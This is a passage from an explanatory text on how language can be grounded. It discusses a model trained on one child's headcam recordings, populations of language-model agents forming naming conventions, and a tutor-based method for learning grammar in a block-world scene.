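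### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

A small version of the sensorigraph exists. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of his waking life in that period. The researchers paired some 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, most of them by his parents.

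Their model consisted of one network for images, which had first learned from the child's video without words, and one for utterances. Both produced vectors in the same space. Training raised the similarity between a frame and the utterance that went with it and lowered its similarity to other utterances. For each frame the program reduced this quantity:

loss = −ln( exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)) )

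Here s₁ is the scaled similarity between the frame and its own utterance, and the other values are the frame's scaled similarities to the utterances of other frames. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 3, the fraction becomes 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. Nobody tells the model which object an utterance is about, or whether it is about anything in view. It can learn "ball" only because balls are in view more often when somebody says the word than at other times.

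The researchers tested the model on 22 categories from the child's surroundings, such as ball, car and crib. In each trial, the model received a word as text and had to choose the matching picture out of four.

| Test | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Model trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% |
| CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the Internet | 66.7% |
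| The model on 64 categories in unfamiliar pictures | 34.7% |

When the researchers shuffled the pairs, so that utterances no longer went with their frames, a newly trained model did little better than guessing.

This result supports Vogt and Smith's view, against Steels and Belpaeme, that learners don't need to know whether communication succeeded. It also shows that a learner can pick up some of Harnad's elementary names from a modest amount of ordinary experience, with a general learning method and no built-in knowledge of language. But the names are nouns for visible things, and performance on the unfamiliar pictures was low.

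The model's training data also depended on the child's own activity. He turned his head towards what interested him, picked things up and threw them, and his parents talked about whatever he was busy with. The camera recorded the results, and Vong and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned from them passively, through still frames and written transcripts. The study therefore shows that one network could learn some words from a record of what a child had done with his body, but not that a learner could do without a body.

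### Language models in a naming game

Language models can also take part in Steels' kind of experiment. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. The agents in each population were copies of the same language model, and the researchers ran the experiment with four models, three from Meta's Llama series and one from Anthropic.

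In each game, two agents drawn at random had to choose a name, usually a single letter, from a list of ten. They chose at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt contained these rules and the agent's last five games, including both players' choices and the result, but did not mention that there was a population.

At first the agents matched about one time in ten, the rate expected by chance with ten names. Within about fifteen rounds, nearly all of them were using the same name. As when "bado" prevailed over "kimu", this happened through pairs of agents acting on their own records of success.

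The winning name was not always random, though. Some models showed no preference between two names when they had no past games in memory, but once they began reacting to one another, populations of them settled on one name much more often than the other. Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name. A large enough minority of these agents could overturn an established convention, and the size required varied greatly between models.

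The names in this game did not refer to any object or category, and any letter would have worked as well as any other. The agents still came to agree almost perfectly. This is a counterexample to Steels' claim that agents without coordinated meanings would succeed only as often as chance allows. It shows that a group can converge on a convention that has no meaning.

The guessing game is better evidence because the hearer has to point to the right object in a scene that changes from game to game. It can do this regularly only if the word goes with some feature of the objects. So the hearer's pointing is the main evidence that the colour agents' words relate to colours, and the agents' agreement on words adds very little.

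Ashery and colleagues could state the rules in English and rely on the language models to treat a partner, a score and a matching choice appropriately, whereas Steels' designers had to program a script for the same purpose. Whether or not the models understand what they say, their conventions grew out of a practice they had taken over from people.

### Learning from conversation in a shared scene

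Katrien Beuls and Paul Van Eecke, of the Brussels school that Steels founded, defend an approach between having agents invent words and training them on text. In *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (2024), they argue that children learn language through purposeful exchanges in a particular setting. A child who hears an unfamiliar sentence can use the situation to guess what the speaker wants, and so learns the sentence's form together with its meaning and use. A language model learns mainly the forms, and they attribute several of its weaknesses to this, including its need for enormous amounts of data, its limited ability to reason as people do, and its tendency to absorb biases.

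Their complaint about reasoning is much less convincing now, because it is hard to describe a model that can set the right sum on an abacus in an unfamiliar room as merely collecting forms. Their complaint about data is still more convincing. GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words, whereas the recordings of the child contain about a quarter of a million. The model trained on those recordings learned far less, but children don't need as many words as GPT-3 to learn to speak.

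As an alternative, Beuls and Van Eecke present experiments in which a learner acquires words and grammar from a tutor. In one of them, the two look at a computer-drawn scene of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders, and the tutor asks questions about it. Learning proceeds like this:

1. The tutor asks, for instance, "How many blue cubes are there?" The learner cannot interpret the question, so the tutor gives the answer, two.
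2. The learner looks for a combination of basic operations, such as selecting the cubes, selecting the blue things and counting, that yields two in this scene. This is its guess at what the tutor meant.
3. It stores the whole question with that guess. Other combinations may also have yielded two, so the guess can be wrong.
4. Later it hears "How many red cubes are there?" By comparing the two questions and their interpretations, it separates the pattern "How many … cubes are there?" from the words "blue" and "red".
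5. Patterns and words that lead to correct answers grow stronger, and their rivals grow weaker, much as in the guessing game.

The colour agents had only single words, but the learner in step 4 ends up with a grammar that people can inspect. Each piece of the grammar has a form and a procedure for applying it to a scene, so the learner can interpret a new combination of familiar pieces by carrying out their procedures. This is part of what Cangelosi found missing from the language games.

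The tutor's questions concern a tiny artificial world, and nobody has shown that the method can approach the range of a language model. By Steels' standard, the meanings also still come from outside, since the tutor chose the words and the researchers chose the operations, such as counting, that the learner can combine. But the learner can check for itself how a sentence applies. If it has interpreted "cube" as "large", it will eventually see a scene with a small cube, count wrongly, and have to revise its interpretation.
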